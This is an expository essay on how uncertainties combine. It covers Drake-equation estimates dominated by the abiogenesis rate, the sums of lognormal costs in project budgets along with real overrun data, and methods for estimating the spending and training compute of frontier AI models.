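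The rate is the hardest to estimate. If life needs a long molecule to assemble by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's length, so modest uncertainty about the length becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. The paper compares this with a protein finding its folded shape by random search, which would take far more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected sequences that do, but there was no such selection before life began. Sandberg and colleagues used a range of 200 OOM for r, which is two standard deviations either side of the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 OOM.

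Because the square-root rule squares each factor's spread, the factors other than r have almost no effect on the spread of N. The variances of those six factors add up to 6.9, while the variance of r is 50² = 2,500, or 99.7% of the total. Learning the exact lifespan of civilisations would reduce the spread of N from 29.3 to 29.2 OOM, whereas learning f_l would reduce it to 2.6. When the paper tests this by setting every other factor to the most optimistic guess in the literature, the chance that N is below 1 is still 41%, and the chance that it is below 1e-10 is 32%.

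### What the cap does to the shape

The distribution of r is symmetric in log space, but f_l is a fraction and cannot exceed 1. If r is 10 or 1e30, life starts on practically every habitable planet and f_l is about 1. If r is 1e-30, f_l is also about 1e-30. The formula f_l = 1 − e^−r therefore maps almost all of the upper half of the distribution to values close to 1 and leaves the lower half almost unchanged. Only about 2% of the probability falls on values of r between 0.01 and 1, so f_l is nearly always either close to 1 or negligible. Its mean is 0.5 and its median is 0.63.

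The distribution of N has a similar shape. About half of the probability is in a hump around 3,000 civilisations, with a spread of 2.6 OOM, and the other half is in a tail that continues below 10^-100. A product of many factors tends towards a lognormal only if no single factor dominates. Here one factor does, and its distribution has two parts, so the distribution of N does too. A lognormal with the same mean and spread in log space would give a 71% chance that N is below 1, instead of 52%. Its mean would be about 10^970 civilisations, although the largest value the model allows is 10^12.

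The cap also explains why a product of best guesses fails here. Multiplying the medians of all seven factors gives

10 × 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.63 × 0.032 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2,000.

This is about 13,000 times smaller than the mean of N and 6,000 times larger than its median. The product of the medians equals the median of the product when every factor is symmetric in log space, as the six log-uniform factors are. The factor f_l is not symmetric, because its values are often far below its median but can never be far above it. Someone who used means as best guesses would get the right mean, about 27 million, but would not learn that the galaxy has about an even chance of being empty.

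The mean of N comes mostly from the small share of cases in which life is common and civilisations last for billions of years. Cutting the longest possible lifespan from 10 billion years to 1 billion would reduce the mean from 27 million to about 3 million, but would raise the chance that N is below 1 only from 52% to 53%.

The median of N is also less informative than it looks. It falls in the low-density region between the hump and the tail, so shifting a few percentage points of probability from one side to the other can change it by a large factor.

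### The choice of 50 OOM

One could object that a spread of 50 OOM is a strange guess. *Where is everybody?*, an article by the modelling-software maker Lumina, calls the range implausibly large. The table below gives the results for other spreads, with the median of r held at 1.

| Spread of r | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 1e-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% |
| 5 OOM | 31% | 1% |
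| 10 OOM | 41% | 10% |
| 21.7 OOM | 48% | 27% |
| 50 OOM | 52% | 39% |
| 100 OOM | 54% | 45% |

The chance of being alone in the galaxy barely depends on whether the spread is 20 OOM or 100, because once r is far below 1, lowering it further makes no difference. That chance does require a spread of several OOM. The chance of being alone in the observable universe is much more sensitive to the spread, and it disappears if life starts easily, since the other six factors cannot bring N below 1e-5. Lumina also tried a narrow distribution for f_l, concentrated around a tenth, and still found a 23% chance that N is below 1. The weaker claim, that an empty galaxy should not be surprising, therefore holds despite the objection.

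The center of the bell curve is also a guess. Sandberg and colleagues chose a median of one start per planet because it was optimistic about alien life, and they report that raising it by 10 OOM has a minor effect. Recalculating gives a drop from 52% to 45%.

Two attempts to reproduce the paper found lower probabilities. Lumina got a median of 1.8 and a 48% chance that N is below 1, and could not find the reason for the difference even after reading the original code. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48%, and 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe. The likely cause is a confusion of units. Lumina's model raises e rather than 10 to a normal variable with a standard deviation of 50, which is a spread of 21.7 OOM. The table's row for that spread matches both attempts, while a spread of 50 OOM reproduces the published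 52% and median of 0.32. Lumina was therefore objecting to a range less than half as wide, in log space, as the paper's.

### Correlated factors

The simulations draw each factor independently. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) had already shown that this assumption can reverse a conclusion. The paper splits the chance that a planet produces a civilisation visible across the universe into three steps: life begins, it reaches the level of present-day humanity, and it becomes visible everywhere. Since nobody has seen such a civilisation, at least one step must be very unlikely. Some philosophers have inferred that finding primitive life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would make the first step look easy and the last one, which humanity still faces, look hard.

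Verendel and Häggström calculated that discovering primitive life lowers the expected chance of the last step if the probabilities of the three steps have independent distributions. The discovery raised that chance when they made the three probabilities equal to one another, with a log-uniform distribution between 1e-100 and 1. The reasoning is that a universe may be generally favorable or unfavorable to complexity, so success at one step is evidence of success at the others. They considered perfect correlation too extreme, but showed that the discovery can still raise the chance when the correlation is slightly weaker.

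Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge the point but reply that they tested two physical sources of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects. Neither source is the general friendliness to complexity that Verendel and Häggström had in mind. Correlation adds little to the spread of N, though, because one factor is so much wider than the others. Even if r and the six other factors were all perfectly correlated, the spread of the uncapped product would rise only from 50.1 to 54.9 OOM. By contrast, the three factors in Verendel and Häggström's model are equally wide, at 29 OOM each, and perfect correlation raises the spread of their product from 50 to 87 OOM.

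### What evidence does to the widest factor

New evidence also changes the widest factor most. Sandberg and colleagues updated their distributions on several versions of our failure to detect other civilisations. Given no civilisation within 18 parsecs (about 59 light years), the chance that N is below 1 rises only from 52% to 57%, but the median of f_l falls from 0.64 to about 3e-6, while the median lifespan falls by only about half. Given that nobody has settled this part of the galaxy, the chance that N is below 1 rises to 99.6%. They conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life rarely starts, and is little evidence about how long civilisations survive. This conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the early steps were below about 7 OOM.

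The updates are less secure than the original distributions. Lumina could not reproduce the settlement result and pointed out that the printed formula for another update does not depend on N. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) criticises the use of N, because the number of civilisations in the galaxy does not indicate how far away they are or whether their signals have had time to arrive. Its model includes distance and how long civilisations transmit, and it finds that the probability of contact tends to be low even under generous assumptions.

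Earth's history offers some evidence about f_l. Life appeared early, which suggests that it starts easily, but if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers would exist only on planets where life started early. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) allows for this selection effect. In its formula, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least the lifespan of Earth's biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear. With a lifespan of 5.3 billion years and a start within 0.2 billion, that is 13 to 1. The simulation is split roughly evenly between cases where planets nearly always produce life and cases where they almost never do. Applying these odds to that split would reduce the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to about 16%.

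That calculation gives the evidence too much weight. Kipping warns that the early date may be wrong and that Earth's conditions may be very rare. Sandberg and colleagues count almost any rocky planet in a habitable zone as Earth-like, so in their model rare conditions would lower f_l. Brewer and colleagues add that an early start does not rule out very low rates. In the simplest formula they discuss, with life appearing after 0.5 billion years on a planet now 4.5 billion years old, the early date is only about three times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under an arbitrarily low one. Rates of 1e-10 and 1e-100 fit the early date equally well.

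Humanity's existence may exclude the lowest rates. Daniel Whitmire's *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that life on Earth is evidence about how easily life starts, against the common view that observers would find themselves on a living planet however rarely life starts. Baak and Snoek apply this to the Drake equation. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−n, which is below 5% when n is below 0.051. They remove every case below that limit. The chance that humanity is alone then falls from 48% to 32% for the galaxy and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe. With the full 50 OOM spread, the same cut would reduce the published 52% to about 23%.

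Brewer and colleagues reach a similar limit by a different argument, in which an observer's existence is evidence only against hypotheses that make it unlikely for observers to exist anywhere. But their limit depends on the number of habitable planets in the whole universe. If the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, life could be much rarer than Baak and Snoek's limit allows and still have started somewhere.

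## Adding up uncertain costs in project budgets

The factors of the Drake equation are multiplied, so the factor with the widest spread determines how uncertain the answer is. To budget a project, an estimator instead divides the work into items, such as the land, tunnels, track and trains of a new railway, and adds up their costs. How much an item adds to the uncertainty of the total therefore depends on its size as well as its spread.

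The total also depends on whether the estimator writes down the mean, the median or the most likely cost of each item. These figures differ for most items because most costs can overshoot by more than they can undershoot. Only the means add up to the corresponding figure for the total.

### Why means add and medians do not

Suppose an item has a 60% chance of costing $1 million and a 40% chance of costing $10 million. Its median and most likely cost are both $1 million, and its mean cost is $4.6 million. Two independent items like this cost a total of $2 million 36% of the time, $11 million 48% of the time and $20 million 16% of the time. The median and most likely totals are both $11 million, although adding the two medians gives $2 million. The mean total is $9.2 million, twice the mean of one item.

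The mean of the total cost equals the sum of the items' means, whether or not the items are independent. A median does not reflect how far costs can exceed it, so the item above would have the same median even if its expensive outcome were $10 billion.

Lognormal costs have the same asymmetry. For example, an item might have a median cost of 1, in any unit of money, and a spread of 0.3 OOM, which is a factor of 2. It then has a 10% chance of costing more than 2.42 and a 10% chance of costing less than 0.41. Relative to the median, a cost above 2.42 adds at least 1.42 to the budget, while a cost below 0.41 saves at most 1, since no cost is below zero. The mean cost is 1.27, and the most likely cost is 0.62.

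### Ten items with a spread of a factor of two

A budget with ten such items could therefore have a total of 6.2, 10 or 12.7, depending on whether the estimator adds the most likely costs, the medians or the means. How often each budget would be enough depends on the distribution of the total, and there is no exact formula for a sum of lognormals. The usual shortcut is the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation, which replaces the sum with a single lognormal with the same mean and variance. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) dates it to a 1960 paper by Fenton and to Wilkinson's use of it from 1934.

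The calculation takes a few lines if the items are independent. A spread of 0.3 OOM is a σ of 0.691 in natural logarithms, so σ² = 0.477. For one item,

mean = exp(0.477 / 2) = 1.269

variance = mean² × (exp(0.477) − 1) = 0.985.

Means add, and so do the variances of independent items, so the total has a mean of 12.69 and a variance of 9.85. In any lognormal, the variance divided by the square of the mean equals exp(σ²) − 1. For the total this ratio is 9.85 / 12.69² = 0.0612, which gives

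σ² of the total = ln(1.0612) = 0.0594, so σ = 0.244

median of the total = 12.69 / exp(0.0594 / 2) = 12.3.

A budget of 10, the sum of the ten median costs, is below the median total of 12.3 by ln(12.3 / 10) = 0.209, or 0.86 standard deviations on the log scale. A normal variable falls at least that far below its mean about 20% of the time, so this budget is enough only about one time in five. A budget of 6.2, the sum of the most likely costs, is enough less than 1% of the time.

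The total is also much less uncertain than the individual items, because an overrun on one item usually coincides with a saving on another. Its σ is 0.244, which is 0.11 OOM or a factor of 1.3. But those savings don't remove the gap between 10 and 12.7, which comes from the choice of figure for each item and grows in proportion to the number of items.

### When each item is uncertain by a factor of ten

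With a spread of 1 OOM per item, the ten medians still add up to 10, but the mean total is 142. The Fenton-Wilkinson formulas now give a median total of 31 and a 26% chance that a budget of 10 is enough. Both figures must be wrong. The total can be below 10 only if every item is below 10, and the chance of that is 0.841 to the tenth power, or 18%. The largest item alone has a median of 32, so the median total must be higher than 32. A numerical calculation gives a median total of about 60 and a chance of about 4% that 10 is enough.

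The approximation fails because it relies on the mean and variance, which in a broad lognormal depend on very rare events. At a spread of 1 OOM, half of the average squared cost, which is used to calculate the variance, comes from outcomes more than 40,000 times the median, which have a probability of about two in a million. A curve that matches the mean and variance therefore fits ordinary outcomes badly. *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* gives the same two conditions for failure, few terms and high dispersion, and adds that the errors are worst in the tails.

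Even when the approximation is accurate near the centre, it is unreliable in the far upper tail. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) reports that the approximation severely underestimates this tail, and instead adds up each item's probability of exceeding the limit on its own. In the first example, the approximation gives a chance of about 5 in a billion that the total exceeds 50, but the chance that a single item exceeds 50 is already 16 times higher.

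*Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) describes another way to fit the approximating curve, a 1982 method by Schwartz and Yeh that adds the items one at a time and matches the mean and variance of the logarithm of the sum. Rare outcomes influence these much less than they influence the mean and variance of the sum itself. For a budget with a few dozen items, it is simpler to simulate the total by drawing a cost for each item and adding the draws. Sandberg and colleagues simulated the Drake equation in the same way, but multiplied the draws.

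### The largest item

*Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* (Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, 2002) studies such sums because the electric currents through very thin insulating layers vary lognormally from place to place, and the total current is their sum. The paper estimates the sum's typical value, meaning the peak of its distribution. It gives a different formula for each of three ranges of σ. In these formulas, n is the number of terms, m is the mean of one term, and C² = exp(σ²) − 1.

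| σ of each item | Spread in OOM | Typical sum | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.11 | n × exp(μ) | 7% |
| Up to 1.25 | Up to 0.54 | n × m × (1 + C²/n)^(−3/2) | 30% |
| 1.25 to 4 | 0.54 to 1.7 | n × m × exp(−1.5 σ² / n^0.585) | 400% |

The first formula is for narrow distributions, where the mean, median and peak nearly coincide. The second follows from the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation. For ten items with a median of 1 each, it gives 11.6 when the spread is 0.3 OOM, but an absurd 1.5 when the spread is 1 OOM. The third formula gives 18 in the latter case. Romeo and colleagues reached it partly by trial, and its errors are large for the broadest distributions. However, an error of a factor of five is small compared with the range over which such sums vary.

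Their reasoning for the broad case starts from the largest term. When one term dominates, the probability that the sum is below x is roughly the probability that every term is below x. The largest of n terms is typically about the value that a single term exceeds with probability 1/n. For ten items with a spread of 1 OOM, that value is 19, close to the 18 from the formula. For a spread of 0.3 OOM, it is only 2.4, while the total is about 12, so no item dominates.

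The next table shows how quickly the largest item grows relative to the others as the spread increases. All ten items have a median of 1, and the last column is the average gap between the two largest items in log space, converted to a ratio.

| Spread of each item | Mean total | Median of the largest item | Largest item divided by the second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM | 12.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
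| 1 OOM | 142 | 32 | 3.4 |
| 2 OOM | 400,000 | 990 | 12 |

At 1 OOM the largest item is typically about half of the total. Using it as the whole sum would therefore underestimate the total by about a factor of two, which is small if each item is uncertain by a factor of ten but unacceptable for a bank loan. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) found, in simulations with 100 terms on average, that estimates of the sum from its largest term became more accurate as σ rose and as the number of terms fell.

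The number of items, n, matters because many small costs can outweigh a large one. Romeo and colleagues compare n with C², the squared coefficient of variation of each item's cost. When n is much larger than C², the law of large numbers applies and the total is close to n times the mean. C² is 0.6 for a spread of 0.3 OOM, 200 for 1 OOM and 1.6 billion for 2 OOM, so a budget with ten very uncertain items has far too few for this approximation to be reliable.

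Most budgets have a dominant item for a simpler reason, which is that some things cost far more than others. Suppose three items have medians of 100, 10 and 1, each with a spread of 0.3 OOM. The first makes up 90% of the expected total but 99% of its variance, since variance grows with the square of the cost. Perfect knowledge of the other two would reduce the standard deviation of the total from 99.8 to 99.3. An estimator with a week to spend should spend it on the first item. (A sum over the stages of training an AI model often works this way, and a sum of computation over evolutionary history does so even more strongly.)

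This rule requires comparing the items' upper ranges as well as their medians. An item with a median of 1 and a spread of 1.5 OOM has a mean of about 390, three times the mean of the item whose median is 100. It will probably be negligible, but it has a one in eleven chance of costing more than 100. A planner who leaves it out because its median is small ignores the largest expected cost in the budget.

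Romeo and colleagues also show that the average of a small sample is misleading. For σ² = 4, a spread of 0.87 OOM, the typical value of a single draw is 1/400 of the mean. Averaging the costs of ten past projects with a spread of 1 OOM will typically give about 1.8 times the median, although the true mean is 14 times the median.

### Correlated items

Costs in one budget are often positively correlated, because a rise in wages or a delay in permits raises many of them at once. This correlation leaves the mean total unchanged but makes the total more uncertain, because high costs on some items are less often offset by low costs on others. If the logarithms of two costs have correlation ρ, and the costs have the same mean and σ, their covariance is mean² × (exp(ρσ²) − 1). Adding the covariances of all 90 ordered pairs to the ten variances gives the variance of the total, and the rest of the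 Fenton-Wilkinson calculation is unchanged. The table applies this to the ten items with a median of 1 and a spread of 0.3 OOM.

| Correlation | Mean total | Median total | Chance that 10 is enough | Budget with an 80% chance of being enough | Chance of a total above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 20% | 15.1 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 33% | 16.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 42% | 17.1 | 13% |
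| 1 | 12.7 | 10 | 50% | 17.9 | 16% |

With perfect correlation, the ten items behave like a single item ten times the size, and the median total equals the sum of their medians. As the correlation rises, the budget of 10 becomes more likely to cover the cost, but the chance of the cost reaching twice that budget also rises, from 2% to 16%. An estimator who assumes independence will mostly underestimate the chance of severe overruns.

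*Global Fluctuations in Physical Systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008), a review of how sums behave in physics, suggests estimating how many of the terms are effectively independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten items have the same relative variance as two independent ones, and a million such items would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. Splitting a budget into finer lines therefore does little to make the total more certain, although a simulation that treats the lines as independent will make it look more certain.

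### What official guidance prescribes

Government agencies have turned most of this into procedure. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* tells estimators to give each item a distribution, allow for correlation, simulate the total and plot the chance that each possible budget is enough. Its first edition, from 2009, named no confidence level as best practice, but reported that experts agreed on at least 50% and that budgets at 70% to 80%, or at the mean, had become common. In the example with ten independent items, the budget would be 12.3 at 50%, 12.7 at the mean, 14.0 at 70% and 15.1 at 80%.

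NASA's *Cost Estimating Handbook* (2015) describes the same kind of simulation. For large projects, the agency's policy generally requires a budget and schedule with a 70% chance that the project will meet both, and funding at no less than the 50% level. The joint requirement is stricter than a 70% chance of meeting the budget alone, because some projects stay within budget but finish late.

An older and simpler method is PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile programme. It was designed for schedules, but estimators use its formula for costs too. They write down an optimistic figure a, a most likely figure m and a pessimistic figure b, and take

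mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6, standard deviation = (b − a) / 6.

PERT then adds the means, which is correct. Their accuracy depends on how the estimator interprets "pessimistic". For the item with a median of 1 and a spread of 0.3 OOM, the true mean is 1.27. If a is the cost that the item has a 1% chance of falling below, and b is the cost that it has a 1% chance of exceeding, the formula gives 1.28. If the estimator uses 5% instead, it gives 0.99, and a budget of ten such items is too low by more than a fifth. For an item with the same median and a spread of 1 OOM, the 1% version gives 35, but the true mean is 14.

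MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, raised a different objection, about schedules. PERT takes the project's duration from the single chain of tasks with the longest expected time. If several chains have to finish before the next stage can start, that stage waits for the slowest, so the estimate should use the expected maximum of their durations. Two independent chains that each take 20 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, will both be finished after 21.7 weeks on average, and five such chains after 23.5. Because delays cost money, a budget based on a PERT schedule also tends to be too low.

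### How far real projects overrun

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth about $90 billion, with the costs estimated when the decision to build was made.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62% |
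| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30% |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39% |

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found that costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects they studied, and that the accuracy of estimates had not improved over 70 years. They concluded that honest error was a poor explanation, since planners would have learned from their mistakes. They argued that promoters deliberately lower their estimates to get projects approved.

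Honest estimators who add medians would produce similar figures, though. In the ten-item example, the total exceeds the sum of the medians by 27% on average, with a standard deviation of 31%, and does so in 80% of cases. The match is partly a coincidence, because the example's spread is arbitrary, and it doesn't show that transport planners made this mistake. But it weakens the argument from persistence, since a habit of adding medians could also last for 70 years if nobody recognised it as an error.

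The size of an overrun also depends on when measurement starts. Love and colleagues (2013), in *Determining the Probability of Project Cost Overruns*, measured overruns from contract award in 276 Australian construction and engineering projects and found an average of 12%. By that stage the design is more definite, and any underestimate in the original proposal has often been discovered.

Cost overruns have a heavier tail in information technology projects than in transport projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average overrun of 27%, about the same as for transport, but the worst sixth overran by 200% on average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2022) covered 5,392 projects and found that overruns follow a power law, whose tail is heavier than that of any lognormal.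 The warning about small samples applies even more strongly here, so a firm that has completed ten IT projects without a large overrun has learned little about its average cost.

One remedy is to base a project's budget on the record of similar projects instead of adding up its items. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated such corrections for the UK Department for Transport. A rail scheme would have to add 40% to its estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The method accounts for correlations and forgotten items because they affected past projects too, but it needs enough past projects that resemble the new one.

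### The cost of developing a frontier AI model

AI developers rarely publish the cost of a single model, so the best evidence comes from company accounts. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents both companies published before selling shares. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025.

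| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | not separate | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Computing for research and development is the largest item at all three, but it does not dominate in the strict sense, because using it as the total would give a figure too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. That error is small for a forecast that spans several orders of magnitude but serious for a company's budget.

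Anthropic has since published official figures in its filing for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of this, and spending on them was 3.8 times as large as a year earlier. Less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

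Most research computing goes to work other than training released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about $500 million of it on final runs. A "cost of training" figure that covers only the final run therefore leaves out between three quarters and nine tenths of the research computing.

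To price a final run, Denain and Wu divide its FLOP by the FLOP a chip actually does in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price. They assume a chip with a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 1e25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Utilisation and price are both uncertain, so Denain and Wu give each a lognormal distribution. The 80% range is 15% to 35% for utilisation in most training and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price.

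The total cost is a sum over models, and the errors in their cost estimates are correlated because market conditions affect all of them. Denain and Wu therefore draw one price and one utilisation for all the models in each round of their simulation. These two inputs alone make the total uncertain by a factor of about 2 either way. If ten equally expensive models each had independent draws, the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of about 1.3, which would be false precision.

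MiniMax's budget also has a dominant uncertain item, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% range from $5 million to $51 million, a spread of 0.3 OOM. The $18 million is about 40% of the cost of all MiniMax's final runs in 2025. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower the share of final runs from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the figures for the other two companies. Finding out how much compute Hailuo 02 used would improve the estimate more than refining the figures for all the smaller models.

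Morrison (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, used measurements from inside the Allen Institute for AI to total the compute spent developing Olmo 3, its family of open models. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of it. Earlier studies, which concentrated on the first stage of training, had reported about 50%.

Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so a dollar spent on research computing buys fewer FLOP. The final run's share of the compute is therefore probably higher than its share of the spending.

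## Estimating the training compute of one AI model

Denain and Wu price a training run starting from its number of FLOP, which most developers of leading models no longer publish. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the two standard ways for outsiders to estimate it. One counts the arithmetic that the model's design and data require, and the other works out how much the chips did in the time they ran. Each method multiplies a few factors, so the factors' errors combine by the square-root rule.

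### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token it makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters (the numbers that the model learns). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

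C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats.

This shortcut is accurate when P includes just the parameters used in arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, layer by layer and got 7.0e18 FLOP. About 150 million of its parameters are used in arithmetic, and it processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 6.8e18 FLOP, 3% less. Including the 62 million parameters in look-up tables, which aren't used in arithmetic, would make the estimate 37% too high.

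The mistake can be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, according to R&D World, but uses about 37 billion per token. Putting the full number into the formula would overstate its compute about 18-fold.

### Counting chip time

The second method multiplies the number of chips N, the running time T in seconds, the peak speed H of each chip in FLOP/s, and the utilization U, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve:

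C = N × T × H × U.

Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30%, its training compute comes to 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP.

Utilization is usually the least certain factor, because chips lose time waiting for memory and the network, and few developers report how much. Epoch AI puts utilization at 30% to 50% for large training runs. Peak speed can also be uncertain, because a chip does more operations per second on less precise numbers. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on one chip for a week at an unreported precision, which Epoch AI says could change the estimate by a factor of four.

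The table gives a rough 90% range for each input, as a factor above or below the estimate. The utilization figures come from the ranges used by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu, and the others are judgements.

| Input | Developer reports the details | Outsider infers them |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 1.1× | 2× |
| Tokens processed | 1.1× | 2× |
| The "6" in the shortcut | 1.1× | 1.1× |
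| **Counting operations, total** | **1.2×** | **2.7×** |
| Number of chips | exact | 1.5× |
| Running time | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| Peak speed | exact | 1.5× |
| Utilization | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| **Counting chip time, total** | **1.3×** | **2.4×** |

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing the hardware utilization. Even for a fully reported model, its "Confident" grade allows for an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, which leaves room for mistakes in the reports.

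### DeepSeek R1 by both methods

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It built R1 by further training V3, whose technical report is unusually detailed. Epoch AI took the number of tokens from that report, 14.8 trillion, and calculated

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP.

The report also gives the chip time. V3 trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 180,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI multiplied this by 14.8 to get 2.66 million chip-hours. DeepSeek mostly used a low-precision number format, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at 1.513e15 FLOP/s. With the middle of Epoch AI's usual utilization range, 39%, the result is

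2.66 million × 3,600 × 1.513e15 × 0.39 = 5.6e24 FLOP.

The two answers differ by a factor of 1.7. Updating combines them in a precision-weighted average of the exponents x, whose spreads are s:

x = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

The exponents are 24.517 for the count of operations and 24.749 for the estimate from hardware time. The count's 90% range of 1.2× is a spread of 0.048 OOM, and the range from 30% to 50% utilization is a spread of 0.067 OOM, so the weights are 432 and 220. The weighted average is 24.595, or 3.9e24 FLOP, with a 90% range from 3.4e24 to 4.6e24. That range excludes the count of operations, which is the better-documented estimate.

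It was too early to average the two estimates. If both spreads were right, the gap between the exponents would have a standard deviation of 0.083 OOM. The actual gap is 0.232 OOM, or 2.8 standard deviations. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 cases, so one of the inputs is probably wrong, and the likely one is utilization. H800s have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections, so Denain and Wu assume that they reach only 15% to 35% of that peak. The geometric mean of that range, 23%, gives 3.3e24 FLOP, which matches the estimate from counting operations.

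With the corrected utilization, the chip-time estimate has a spread of 0.14 OOM, and its weight falls to 49, about a tenth of the total. The average is 3.3e24 FLOP, with a 90% range of a factor of 1.19 instead of the 1.2 from counting alone, so the second estimate hardly improves the answer. It did expose a bad assumption about the hardware.

### Inputs that the two estimates share

Epoch AI calculated the chip-hours by multiplying the hours per trillion tokens by the number of tokens, so the number of tokens enters both calculations. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, both answers would be half the true figure and would still agree. The comparison tests the parameters, the hours per trillion tokens, the peak speed and the utilization, but not the reported 14.8 trillion tokens.

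A hardware estimate can depend on the operation count without the forecaster noticing, because estimators learn what utilization is typical from runs whose operations someone has counted. If a forecaster's utilization range for the H800 is based partly on DeepSeek's own run, the hardware estimate partly repeats the operation count.

For two estimates with the same spread s and a correlation ρ between their errors, the spread of the average is

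s × √((1 + ρ)/2).

Averaging two estimates that each have a spread of s reduces the spread to 0.71s if their errors are independent, and to 0.87s if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging doesn't reduce the spread at all. Estimates based on separate data, such as a token count from the developer and electricity records from the data centre, would be much closer to independent than two figures from one technical report.

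### Models with few published details

Less information is available for most leading models. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, Epoch AI had only the company's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, with a point estimate of 3.4e25, close to the geometric mean of the bounds. This is the chip-time method with chip-hours inferred from the training cost, so the price per chip-hour becomes another uncertain factor.

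Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. At the H100's peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s and 30% to 50% utilization, that would be 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP implies 57% utilization, which is above its own typical range. The true number could easily be half that estimate.

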